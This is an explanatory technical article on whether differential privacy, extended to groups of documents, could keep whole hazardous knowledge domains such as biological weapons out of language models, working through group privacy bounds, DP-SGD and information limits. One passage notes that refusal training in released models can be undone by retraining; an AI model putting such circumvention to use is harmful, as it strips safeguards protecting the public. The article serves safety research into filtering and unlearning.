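# Group privacy for an entire knowledge domain

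## Differential privacy and the proposal to exclude a domain

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in a dataset can affect the result of a computation. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 so that hospitals, census offices and companies could publish statistics without exposing the people in the data. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where the records are training examples and the result is a trained model. A language model trained this way is nearly the same whether or not any one document was in its training data.

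That property suggests a use mostly unrelated to privacy. Developers worry about models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and such a model learns much of the subject from documents about it. If the limit on one document also applied to all of those documents together, a developer could train on the open web and still get a model that behaves as though the web had contained nothing on the subject. Whether the limit applies to that many documents depends on the details of the definition.

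### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing a single record turns one into the other. Training involves chance (which examples come up at each step, what noise goes in), so two runs on the same data give different models, and the thing to compare between neighbours is the probability of each kind of outcome. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call a procedure M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

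Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any event, such as "the model can recite this phone number", by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The bound works in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable.

The number ε is the privacy loss, or the privacy budget when someone fixes it in advance. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so an event with one chance in 10,000 when the record is absent may become nearly certain when the record is present. A large ε means that the mathematics no longer rules out a serious leak, but it does not prove that anything leaked. Dwork and Roth point out that missing a target of, say, ε = 15 can mean anything from a harmless technicality to exposure of the whole database.

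The allowance δ covers rare outcomes for which the factor does not hold. It must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because with δ around that size, a procedure could publish a few people's records in full and still satisfy the definition.

For example, suppose a corpus holds a million documents and 300 of them mention a certain toxin. Anyone who sees the exact count and already knows every document but one can work out whether the last one mentions the toxin. To prevent this, the curator adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, at a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, so the published figure might be 298.6 or 303.1. One document changes the true count by at most one, which shifts the noise curve by at most one unit. The curve's height at any point therefore changes by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65,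 which is the limit the definition sets.

The published count is typically off by 2, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. The noise hides any one document about the toxin, but a reader still learns that the corpus contains about 300 such documents. Enough noise to hide all 300 would make the count useless.

The inventors of differential privacy meant it to allow general conclusions while limiting how much the results depend on any one participant. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off, but in their view the study has not leaked his information, because it would have reached the same conclusion without him. Someone who wants to keep a whole subject out of a model is trying to block a general conclusion, so using differential privacy for this goes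 against its original purpose.

### What counts as one record

The inequality does not define a "record", and the choice of definition, called the privacy unit, can change what the guarantee protects. If the unit in a film recommendation system is a single rating, the system can hide that a user watched a particular film but not, as Dwork and Roth note, the user's enthusiasm for cowboy westerns. Hiding that requires the unit to be the user's entire viewing history. For text, *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling* (2024) lists three possible units: all the documents by one author, one document, or one word. The same ε gives a much stronger guarantee when the unit is all of an author's documents than when it is one word.

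None of these units corresponds well to a piece of knowledge. A fact about a person can appear in other people's messages, so withholding everything that person wrote does not remove it from the data. User-level differential privacy can do no better than such withholding, according to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). A secret that appears in enough records is also poorly protected, because the algorithm handles it like common knowledge and can reveal it, according to *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023).

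The obvious fix is to define the privacy unit by the information itself. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, describe "secret-level" differential privacy, in which all the examples that contain one secret form a single unit. Their main example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own code and wants to keep one team's algorithms from the other teams. They reject differential privacy for this purpose because it reduces accuracy too much, and instead bound the chance that someone reconstructs a secret. Even under that looser standard, they think the hardest part in practice may be deciding what counts as a secret and which examples contain it, and a topic such as virology has much vaguer boundaries than a trading algorithm.

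### How DP-SGD trains a model

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each training example has a gradient, which is the direction to adjust the parameters so that the model does better on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats with another batch. DP-SGD limits how much any single example can affect each step. Ganesh and colleagues describe it as follows.

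1. **Sampling.** Each example enters the batch independently with a fixed small probability, so any given document sits out most rounds.
2. **Clipping.** The trainer computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a set length C down to C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 passes unchanged.
3. **Noise.** The trainer adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The noise multiplier σ is therefore the ratio of the noise to the most that one example could have contributed.
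4. **Repetition.** The trainer divides the noisy sum by the intended batch size, updates the parameters, and goes back to sampling, for a fixed number of rounds.

Every training round adds some privacy loss. Adding up the ε and δ of all the rounds gives a crude total. Modern accounting software tracks the whole probability distribution of the loss and reaches a much smaller total for the same run. Google has used DP-SGD at scale, pretraining its language model VaultGemma with it from the start.

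DP-SGD can learn for the same reason that the noisy count was still informative. With C = 1 and σ = 1, one document moves the sum by at most 1, about the size of the noise, so its effect is hard to detect. If 200 documents in the batch all push in the same direction, they can move the sum by 200 while the noise stays the same size. The model can therefore learn what many documents have in common, whether that is English grammar or the chemistry of nerve agents.

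### Hazardous domains

A domain here means all the training documents that carry knowledge of one topic. It is hazardous if that knowledge could help someone do serious damage. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity as the usual candidates. Much of this material is dual-use, meaning the same facts also help vaccine researchers or network defenders.

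Most safeguards leave the knowledge in the model and restrict access to it, for example by training the model to refuse certain questions. This defence is weak once a developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then undo the refusals with a little retraining. Removing the knowledge after training has not worked much better so far. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can rapidly reverse such removal, and that filtering the material out of the training data beforehand holds up better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of such filtering, argues that an attacker will find it much harder to extract knowledge that a model never acquired.

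Some developers already exclude material from their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two biological models as examples. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. For models in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-relevant training data among its priorities.

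Filtering removes only the documents that someone finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the datasets behind leading models are so large that it is difficult to be sure every relevant document has been removed. A guarantee that also covered the documents a filter missed would be very useful.

### The proposal

The idea of getting such a guarantee from differential privacy follows almost directly from how researchers define machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model. Ideally, unlearning produces the model that the developer would have got by retraining from scratch without that data. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers accept an approximation, which they judge by a criterion borrowed from differential privacy. An unlearning method succeeds if, for every set of possible models, the probability of producing a model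 in that set is within a factor e^ε, plus δ, of the probability under retraining.

If the developer trained the original model with differential privacy, that model is already close, in this sense, to one trained without any given document, so a request to remove that document requires no further work. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make this point about single examples in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They add that larger sets need separate accounting, which weakens the guarantee, and that removing a concept is a different task from removing listed examples.

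*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) gives a limit on how many records private training can cover in this way for convex problems, in which the error surface is a single bowl. With n training records, d parameters and a tolerated excess error of α, the number of removable records is at most on the order of nεα / √(d·log(1/δ)), unless the developer stores extra information about the training data. The limit rises with more data and falls with more parameters. Language models have billions of parameters and their training is not convex, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but it does show that the number of records covered is limited.

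The proposal takes the set to be an entire domain. Write G for all the documents on, say, the making of biological weapons, and D∖G for the training data without them. The developer demands that, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε_G) · Pr[M(D∖G) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with the two datasets exchanged. Here ε_G is the domain budget, the privacy loss allowed for all of G taken as one unit. Let S be the models that pass an expert examination on growing a dangerous pathogen, and suppose that training without G produces such a model one time in a thousand. With ε_G = 0.1, training on everything produces one at most 1.1 times in a thousand, plus δ. With ε_G = 7 the bound comes out above 1, and it says nothing about the examination.

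If a developer could afford a small ε_G, the guarantee would have real advantages over a filter. It would hold for every examination at once, including ones that nobody has written yet. It would also survive release. Differential privacy has a property called closure under post-processing: no later computation on the output can increase the privacy loss unless it draws on the private data again. Clever prompts and further training on unrelated text are computations of that kind. (An attacker who trains the model on weapons documents of their own is adding new data, and no guarantee about the original training run could prevent that.)

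The most ambitious version also needs no list of documents. The developer sets the privacy loss for a single document so low that any k documents together stay within ε_G. This protects every domain of up to k documents, including those that no filter would have caught.

The closest published discussion is about facts in general, not weapons. In *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that document-level privacy fails to protect a fact repeated in many documents, and they consider widening the unit to cover several records. They see two obstacles: someone would still have to find out how many documents contain the fact, which can be worded in many ways, and the extra noise might make the model significantly worse. The first obstacle applies even to the version without a list, because the developer has to choose k.

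Two related approaches avoid a privacy budget for the domain. For copyright, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model's outputs with those of a model that had no access to a given work. This standard protects the work's wording but explicitly not its ideas, so it would not help with a weapons recipe. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) address whole topics, but they work on the dataset, looking for the smallest set of examples whose deletion moves the remaining data far from the unwanted topic while keeping it close to everything else. Like a filter, their method needs samples of the topic to start from.

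The guarantee is also limited, whatever the value of ε_G, because it compares the model with one trained on D∖G, which may itself contain a fair amount of knowledge about the domain. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that developers can remove particular pieces of data, such as a paper on designing viruses, but not a general pattern spread across many sources, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

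Whether the proposal works therefore depends on how fast the privacy loss grows as the group goes from one document to the thousands or millions that make up a domain. It also depends on what the model could still learn if a developer kept the loss for the whole group small.

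## How the guarantee weakens as the group grows

The definition of differential privacy limits how much one document can change the output probabilities. We can get a limit for a whole domain by removing its documents one at a time and tracking how much each removal can change those probabilities.

### Removing one document at a time

If the domain G contains k documents, we can remove them from the training data D one at a time. Let D_i be the data after i removals, so D_0 is the full training data and D_k is D∖G. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies to each consecutive pair. The intermediate datasets are needed only for the argument, and nobody has to train on them.

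Start with δ = 0. For any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D_0) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_1) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D_2) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S].

Each removal multiplies the bound by e^ε, so k removals multiply it by e^(kε). The group loss ε_k is therefore at most kε, and reversing the chain gives the same limit in the other direction. This result is called the group privacy lemma.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and training without G produces a model that passes the expert examination on growing a pathogen one time in a thousand. If G holds 10 documents, training on everything, including G, produces a passing model at most 2.7 times in a thousand. With 50 documents, the limit rises to 148 times in a thousand. With 70, it exceeds a thousand in a thousand, so the guarantee no longer limits how often training produces a passing model.

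A positive δ makes matters worse, because each link adds its own δ and the factors from earlier links multiply it. After two links,

Pr[M(D_0) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D_2) ∈ S] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D_2) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε).

After k links the allowance has grown to

δ_k = δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The last step uses the formula for a geometric sum. Vadhan (2017) gives this proof in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, then rounds the sum up to k·e^(kε)·δ, which is easier to remember but about 17 times larger for 10 documents at ε = 1. In *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, he corrects several later passages that had dropped the factor k, and notes that the same proof allows 1/(e^ε − 1) in place of k. All of these versions contain e^(kε), so the choice between them hardly affects how large a group the lemma can cover.

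### Where the bound becomes vacuous

Once δ_k reaches 1, the inequality allows any probability at all, and the guarantee for the group is vacuous. Setting δ_k = 1 and solving for k gives roughly

k = ln(1/δ)/ε.

The table uses δ = 10^−10, a reasonable choice for a corpus of a hundred million documents.

| Documents in the group | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ε_k = 1, δ_k = 1.6 × 10^−9 | ε_k = 10, δ_k = 1.3 × 10^−6 | ε_k = 20, δ_k = 0.008 |
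| 100 | ε_k = 10, δ_k = 2.1 × 10^−5 | vacuous (kε = 100) | vacuous (kε = 200) |
| 1,000 | vacuous (kε = 100) | vacuous (kε = 1,000) | vacuous (kε = 2,000) |
| 10,000 | vacuous (kε = 1,000) | vacuous (kε = 10,000) | vacuous (kε = 20,000) |
| Vacuous from | 208 documents | 24 documents | 13 documents |

δ_k stays below 1 in four of the twelve combinations, but only one of those, 10 documents at ε = 0.1, gives a useful guarantee. In the other three, the factor e^(kε) is at least 22,000, so the bound for the examination is above 1 even though δ_k is still small. A smaller δ barely helps, because the group size at which δ_k reaches 1 depends on the logarithm of δ. At ε = 1, making δ ten billion times smaller raises that size from 24 documents to 47.

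With δ = 0, the bound never becomes strictly vacuous. Vadhan points out that even when the two datasets differ in every record, any output that is possible with one is possible with the other. But the guarantee can be very weak. For models that fail the examination, with kε = 100, the lemma guarantees only that the probability of getting a failing model from training on everything is at least e^(−100), or about 1 in 3 × 10^43, times the probability without G.

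### Two other ways to measure the loss

δ_k grows so quickly partly because ε and δ reduce the privacy loss to two numbers. Other formulations describe more of the loss's distribution, and these suit procedures that add Gaussian noise, such as DP-SGD.

For a single output y, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times likelier y is with the document than without it. The loss is positive when y suggests that the document is present and negative when y suggests that it is absent. The loss is random because the output is random. Bun and Steinke (2016) introduced zero-concentrated differential privacy, which has one parameter, ρ, in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Roughly, it requires that large losses be no more likely than under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The formal condition uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are,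 indexed by a number α. For every α above 1, the divergence between the outputs on neighbouring datasets must be at most ρα.

Bun and Steinke prove that a group of k documents then has parameter k²ρ. Their proof uses the same chain of datasets and an inequality that bounds the divergence across two links in terms of the divergence across each. If the bound for k − 1 documents is (k − 1)²ρα, adding one more link raises it to k(k − 1)ρα and contributes another kρα, for a total of k²ρα. Dwork and Rothblum had proved a nearly tight version for their own variant earlier that year, in a paper also called *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), but their result covered a narrower range of group sizes.

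Growth with k² looks worse than growth with k, but ρ measures the loss on a squared scale, much as variance does. The standard deviation of the loss is about √(2ρ), and multiplying ρ by k² multiplies that by k. The conversion back to ε shows the same thing. A procedure with parameter ρ is (ε, δ)-differentially private with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so for a group

ε_k = k²ρ + 2k√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

While the loss is small, the second term dominates, so ε_k grows roughly linearly in k. The k² term equals the second term only when ε_k reaches 8 ln(1/δ), which is 184 at δ = 10^−10, far beyond the point where the guarantee becomes worthless.

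This account does let the developer keep the allowance δ fixed as the group grows. Suppose ρ is about 0.0106, which gives one document ε = 1 at δ = 10^−10. For 10 documents, ε_k is 11 at the same δ, whereas the basic lemma gives ε_k = 10 with an allowance 13,000 times larger. For 100 documents, the basic lemma gives no guarantee, and this account gives ε_k = 205, which is formally a guarantee but too weak for any developer to rely on.

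*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) measures the loss by how well the best possible test could tell, from the output alone, whether the document was in the data. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting the document is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred at 0 or at μ. The paper describes μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, a test can keep both its false alarm rate and its miss rate to 7%, and at μ = 6 to about 0.1%.

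For a group of k documents, μ becomes kμ. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) explains this with the same chain of datasets. Given a test's chance of raising the alarm on one dataset, the guarantee limits its chance on the next, and these limits compound along the chain. With Gaussian noise, each step shifts the centre of the curve by at most μ, so k steps shift it by at most kμ.

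This version is more informative for the examination. Suppose one document has μ = 0.1 and the pass rate without G is again one in a thousand. One document can raise the rate to at most 0.14%, 10 documents to 1.8%, 30 to 46% and 60 to 99.8%. The guarantee weakens gradually here rather than suddenly, but it is still gone after a few dozen documents.

The two Gaussian accounts are consistent. If a curator publishes a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then μ = 1/σ and ρ = 1/(2σ²), so ρ = μ²/2. Multiplying μ by k therefore multiplies ρ by k².

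### Why a better proof cannot remove the growth

All these results come from the same chain of worst cases. A very simple procedure reaches the limit, so the chain does not overstate the total, as chains of worst cases easily can.

In the earlier example, 300 documents mention a toxin, and the count is published with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Because the noise is symmetric, the published figure is 300 or more with probability ½. If all 300 documents are removed, the true count is zero, and the probability of a figure of 300 or more falls to ½·e^(−150). The ratio of these probabilities is e^150, which is exactly e^(kε) for k = 300 and ε = 0.5, so any general bound that grew more slowly than kε would be false for this count. Gaussian noise on a count also reaches the bounds k²ρ and kμ exactly.

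Treating the group as having a loss of kε gives a slightly loose bound on how much k copies of a document can raise the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as an examination mark. The bound is tanh(kε/2), and *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that no procedure reaches it for k above 1. With δ = 0, the true maximum for an even number of copies is 1 − e^(−kε/2), and a noisy count again attains it. For two copies at ε = 1, the maximum is 0.632 instead of 0.762.

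This correction is small for anyone who needs strong protection. To keep the rise below 0.1, kε must stay under 0.20 by the simple formula and under 0.21 by the exact one, so the exact formula allows a developer about 5% more documents.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* shows that if a large group shares a fixed total loss, so that each document has only a tiny ε, the worst case for the group approaches the problem of telling apart two Laplace curves whose centres differ by that total, as in the noisy count. The approximation is already very close for a group of four.

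### Why the square-root saving does not carry over

Privacy losses often add up more slowly than linearly. If a curator runs k separate analyses on the same data, each with loss ε, the total loss grows roughly with √k, with a small increase in δ. DP-SGD depends on this slower growth because its thousands of training steps would otherwise exhaust any privacy budget. If the same rate applied to groups, the privacy loss for a domain of 10,000 documents would be 100 times the loss for one document, instead of 10,000 times.

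The reduction occurs because, as Vadhan explains, some of the k outputs happen to be evidence that the document is present and others that it is absent. With fresh noise in every analysis, much of this evidence cancels out, just as a long series of coin flips ends up fairly near an even split.

Removing k documents from one analysis involves only one output and one draw of noise. The loss for the group is still a sum of k terms, one for each link in the chain, but every term concerns the same output. A high noisy count is equally strong evidence that the first document, the second and the three-hundredth are present. Each term is then +ε, so the terms add up to kε without cancelling.

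In the Gaussian account, the difference comes from the directions of the shifts. Suppose one document affects 100 separate counts, each with its own noise and μ = 0.1. It shifts the results by 0.1 in each of 100 perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras the total shift is √100 × 0.1 = 1, which is borderline private. Now suppose 100 documents all affect a single count with μ = 0.1. Their shifts are all in the same direction, so the total is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which reveals whether the documents were included almost every time.

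Cancellation does return if every document receives its own noise. In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own record before anyone collects it. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that in this setting, when each record has loss ε, the group loss is at most

kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−10, a group of 1,000 records has a loss of about 26 instead of 100. But the extra noise makes counts less accurate. At ε = 0.5, a count over a million documents is typically off by about 2 when a trusted curator adds the noise once. Randomising each document locally raises that error to about 2,000, which is too large for the count to detect the 300 documents about the toxin.

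DP-SGD falls between these cases. It adds noise to the summed gradients, not to each document, but it also draws a random batch at every step. Van Dijk and Nguyen note that the general bound may therefore be loose for DP-SGD, and *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) reports growth with √k in its own analysis.

### What a vacuous bound means

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, notes that for c participants the definition bounds the change in any probability by a factor of e^(εc), which she thinks may be tolerable when c is small. For larger groups, she writes, "we should expect privacy bounds to disintegrate with increasing group size", because the aim is to release aggregate information about large groups. The content common to documents on bioweapons is aggregate information of this kind.

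Some algorithms rely on this breakdown. For example, an algorithm that publishes phrases from a corpus can count the documents containing each phrase, add Laplace noise, and publish the phrase only if the noisy count is above a threshold. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−10, a threshold of about 23 gives a phrase that occurs in one document one chance in ten billion of appearing, which δ allows. A phrase that occurs in 50 documents is almost certain to appear. Bun and Steinke observe that such methods exploit the point at which the group guarantee becomes vacuous. For these algorithms, crossing the threshold near ln(1/δ)/ε changes what is published.

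Like a large ε, though, a vacuous bound does not show that anything leaks. A procedure that ignores its training data and always returns the same model also satisfies the definition with ε = 2 and δ = 10^−10. With those values, the lemma's bound is vacuous from 13 documents on, yet the model contains nothing from any of them. The lemma uses only ε, δ and k, so it gives the same bound for this procedure as for the one that publishes phrases. When a developer trains at ε = 2 and a domain has 10,000 documents, the lemma therefore cannot establish whether the model learned the domain. Finding out requires either a finer calculation for the particular training procedure or a test of the model.

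A developer who wants a proof in advance has to use the lemma in reverse and set the loss for one document at ε_G/k. For a domain budget of 0.1 and 10,000 documents, that is ε = 0.00001. The allowance then stays small, because the terms in the sum for δ_k all lie between 1 and 1.11. Their sum makes δ_k about 10,500 times δ, or roughly one in a million when δ = 10^−10. The problem is the tiny ε. Bun and Steinke remark that strong guarantees for large groups are good for privacy but bad for usefulness, because they also protect "global" information that is not specific to any person or small group.

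## What a model can learn when every domain is protected

A value of ε low enough to hide any 10,000 documents on bioweapons also hides any 10,000 documents on beekeeping or tax law. A model trained under this guarantee would learn nothing from a corpus made up of a few large domains. From a corpus made up of thousands, it could still learn much of what the domains have in common, but nothing that only one domain contains.

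### The argument that nothing is left to learn

Vadhan remarks that differential privacy stops being useful when ε falls below 1/n, where n is the number of records. By the group privacy lemma, the privacy loss for all n documents together is at most nε, which is then below 1. Training on the whole corpus can therefore make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely as training on nothing would. A model trained on nothing produces random characters, so its chance of writing a grammatical paragraph is practically zero, and it remains practically zero when multiplied by 2.7.

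Vadhan also gives a version of the argument for statistical distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two procedures give to the same event. If changing one record can shift any probability by at most 1/(2n), then replacing all n records can shift it by at most ½. At least half of the time, the procedure could then have drawn its output without looking at the data, and Vadhan calls such a procedure useless.

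The lemma also applies to whole domains in place of documents. Suppose that every document belongs to exactly one domain and that every domain has the budget ε_G. Removing the domains one at a time gives a total privacy loss of at most ε_G times the number of domains. If that product is small, the model has learned next to nothing from the entire corpus. For a given ε_G, the bound for the corpus grows with the number of domains, but the limit on each domain is strict however many there are.

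### What one domain can contribute

With δ = 0, the definition limits the effect of a domain on any test. Let p₀ be the probability that training without the domain produces a model that passes, and p₁ the probability with it. Then

p₁ ≤ e^(ε_G) · p₀.

The same inequality applies to failing, so 1 − p₁ is at least e^(−ε_G) · (1 − p₀). Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves a version of the first bound for classification, in which the chance of predicting an unfamiliar label correctly is at most e^ε times the chance that the best guess is right, plus δ. His proof needs only a weak kind of privacy that hides an example's label but not the example itself. If a model could otherwise only guess, it would score 25% on four-option questions about the domain. With a domain budget of 0.1 it can score at most 27.6%, and with a budget of 1 at most 68%.

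We can also bound the total information that the model carries about the domain. With δ = 0, the privacy loss of any single output is at most ε_G. Vadhan notes that the average of this loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the domain's content is unknown and the rest of the corpus is known, the information that the model carries about the content is the average divergence between the distribution of models that each possible content would produce and the mixture of those distributions. Replacing the mixture with the distribution of models trained without the domain can only increase that average, so the information is at most ε_G nats.

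One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With a domain budget of 1, a model can therefore learn at most about 1.44 bits of the domain's content, whether the domain has ten documents or ten million. For budgets below 1, Vadhan proves that the average loss is at most 2ε_G², which is much smaller than the budget itself when the budget is small. At ε_G = 0.1, that is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits.

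A single bit can still matter. If the rest of the corpus narrows a synthesis to two possible routes, one more bit is enough to identify the correct one. A model that would otherwise guess between the routes could pick the correct one up to 82% of the time with a domain budget of 1, and at most 55% of the time with a budget of 0.1.

The information limit is an average, but a developer may care more about what a model can learn reliably, which packing lower bounds address. Suppose all k documents in a domain describe the same procedure, which could be any of 2^b variants. For each variant, there is a set of models that reproduce that variant and no other. Suppose also that, whichever variant the documents describe, training produces a model from that variant's set at least half the time.

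Now take the documents away. By the group privacy lemma, training still produces a model from any given variant's set with probability at least ½·e^(−kε). The 2^b sets do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1:

2^b · ½ · e^(−kε) ≤ 1, which gives b ≤ 1 + 1.44kε.

The model can therefore learn at most 1.44ε bits from each document. (The bound includes an extra 1 because guessing already gets a one-bit question right half the time.) At ε = 0.1, that is 0.144 bits per document, so the model needs about 690 documents to learn a procedure of 100 bits, roughly the content of a dozen characters of uncompressed text. If a domain budget of 0.1 is spread over 10,000 documents, ε is 0.00001, and the model would need about 6.9 million documents to learn the same procedure.

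A small positive δ hardly changes these limits for one domain. At ε = 0.00001 and δ = 10^−10, the packing bound stops applying only when the group exceeds about 2.3 million documents. That is far more than the domain contains, though far fewer than the hundred million documents in a large corpus.

### The budget sorts topics by size

Suppose that 5% of models trained without the hazardous documents would pass an exam on growing a pathogen, and the developer will let that double to 10%. The factor e^(ε_G) can then be at most 2, so ε_G can be at most ln 2, or 0.69. The developer also wants to raise the pass rate on a beekeeping exam from 5% to 95%. That is a factor of 19, which requires a budget of at least ln 19, or 2.94.

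In the version of the proposal that needs no list of documents, a single ε applies to every document, and a topic's budget is ε times the number of documents on that topic. The beekeeping budget has to be 4.25 times the pathogen budget, so beekeeping needs 4.25 times as many documents. If there are 10,000 pathogen documents, ε can be at most 0.000069, and beekeeping needs about 42,500 documents. With 20,000, the beekeeping pass rate could not exceed 20%. With 42,500, the bound allows a pass rate of 95%, but DP-SGD may well do worse.

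By the same arithmetic, a large hazardous topic loses its protection. At ε = 0.000069, a topic with 100,000 documents has a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the limit on the examination is far above 100%. Documents about computer security probably far outnumber documents about any one rare disease. A uniform budget would therefore keep knowledge of the rare disease out of the model well before it kept out methods of attacking networks.

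A developer could avoid this by giving hazardous documents a smaller ε than harmless ones, but would then have to identify the hazardous documents, which a uniform budget was meant to make unnecessary.

### How many domains there are

If a corpus has five domains, each with a budget of 0.1, its total loss is at most 0.5. No outcome is then more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as it would be with no training data, and all five domains together can convey at most 0.72 bits. The impossibility argument holds for this corpus, and adding documents to the domains would not raise these limits.

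With 10,000 domains and the same budget for each, the total loss can reach 1,000. The factor e^1,000 is about 10^434, which places no practical limit on how well the model does on any one test. For example, a corpus of a hundred million documents has 10,000 domains if each contains 10,000 documents. Its per-document ε is 0.00001, a thousand times larger than 1/n, the level at which Vadhan considers the definition useless.

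Suppose every domain gives the same evidence on a yes-or-no question about English, such as whether adjectives usually come before nouns. The curator subtracts the number of domains voting "no" from the number voting "yes", adds Laplace noise at scale 1/ε_G, and publishes whether the result is positive. If N domains all vote the same way, the published answer is right with probability 1 − ½·e^(−N·ε_G). No other procedure with the same privacy guarantee can be more accurate on both possible answers. The table uses ε_G = 0.1 and δ = 0.

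| Domains that agree | Largest change in any probability | Most information they can convey | Best accuracy on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.1 | 0.14 bits | 55% |
| 5 | factor of 1.65 | 0.72 bits | 70% |
| 50 | factor of 148 | 7.2 bits | 99.7% |
| 500 | factor of 5 × 10^21 | 72 bits | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | factor of 10^434 | 1,443 bits | almost 100% |

A pattern that appears in only one domain stays close to a coin flip, while the model is almost certain to learn one that appears in 50. The domains take the place of the patients in Dwork and Roth's smoking study. The model can still learn facts about English because they don't depend on any one domain, just as the study's conclusion doesn't depend on any one patient. It can also learn hazardous knowledge that appears in enough domains. If brewing, veterinary medicine, vaccine production and several dozen other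 subjects all explain how to culture microorganisms, the model can learn how from them.

The third column, however, shows a difficulty that isn't apparent from the factor of 10^434. With δ = 0, all 10,000 domains together can convey only 1,443 bits, about as much as 180 characters of uncompressed text. The model can learn any one shared pattern almost perfectly, but it can't learn very many. Each extra question uses some of the budget, and at 99.7% accuracy per answer, the voting scheme can handle 200 questions. A language model has to learn much more than that, since just recording which of 20,000 common words can serve as nouns takes 20,000 answers.

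Allowing a small δ lets the voting scheme settle considerably more questions. With Gaussian noise and δ = 10^−10, it can settle about 3,000 at the same accuracy with the same 10,000 domains. The number also grows faster as the corpus gains domains. According to Vadhan, the number of counts a curator can answer usefully grows roughly in proportion to the number of records when δ = 0, and roughly with the square of the number of records when δ is positive. With a million domains, the scheme could settle about 20,000 questions with Laplace noise and about 30 million with Gaussian noise.

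When the domains agree completely, a positive δ removes the limit. Suppose each domain votes for one complete grammar of English, and the curator applies the kind of noisy threshold used to publish phrases. With ε_G = 0.1 and δ = 10^−10, the threshold is about 224 votes. A grammar that all 10,000 domains support will almost certainly pass and be published in full, however long it is. Real text does not contain a finished grammar, and DP-SGD has to assemble one from noisy gradients, which is more like settling many separate questions. Still, the example rules out any general theorem that a privacy guarantee for every domain leaves nothing to learn.

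### Domains as users

User-level differential privacy addresses a closely related problem. For example, a phone company that trains a keyboard model on its customers' messages wants to hide everything that any one customer wrote, which may be thousands of messages. The privacy unit is a user with m examples, and researchers have studied how much accuracy a model loses when it protects each of n such users. Their results also apply to domains if we treat each domain as a user.

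The simple method applies the group privacy lemma to each user's m examples. Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, point out that the error due to privacy then stays the same however many examples each user contributes. They do better by exploiting the similarity between users, for example when estimating an average.

1. Compute each user's own average over their m examples.
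2. Find, with differential privacy, a narrow interval that contains most of these averages.
3. Move any average outside the interval to its nearest edge.
4. Take the mean of the results and add noise in proportion to the width of the interval, divided by nε.

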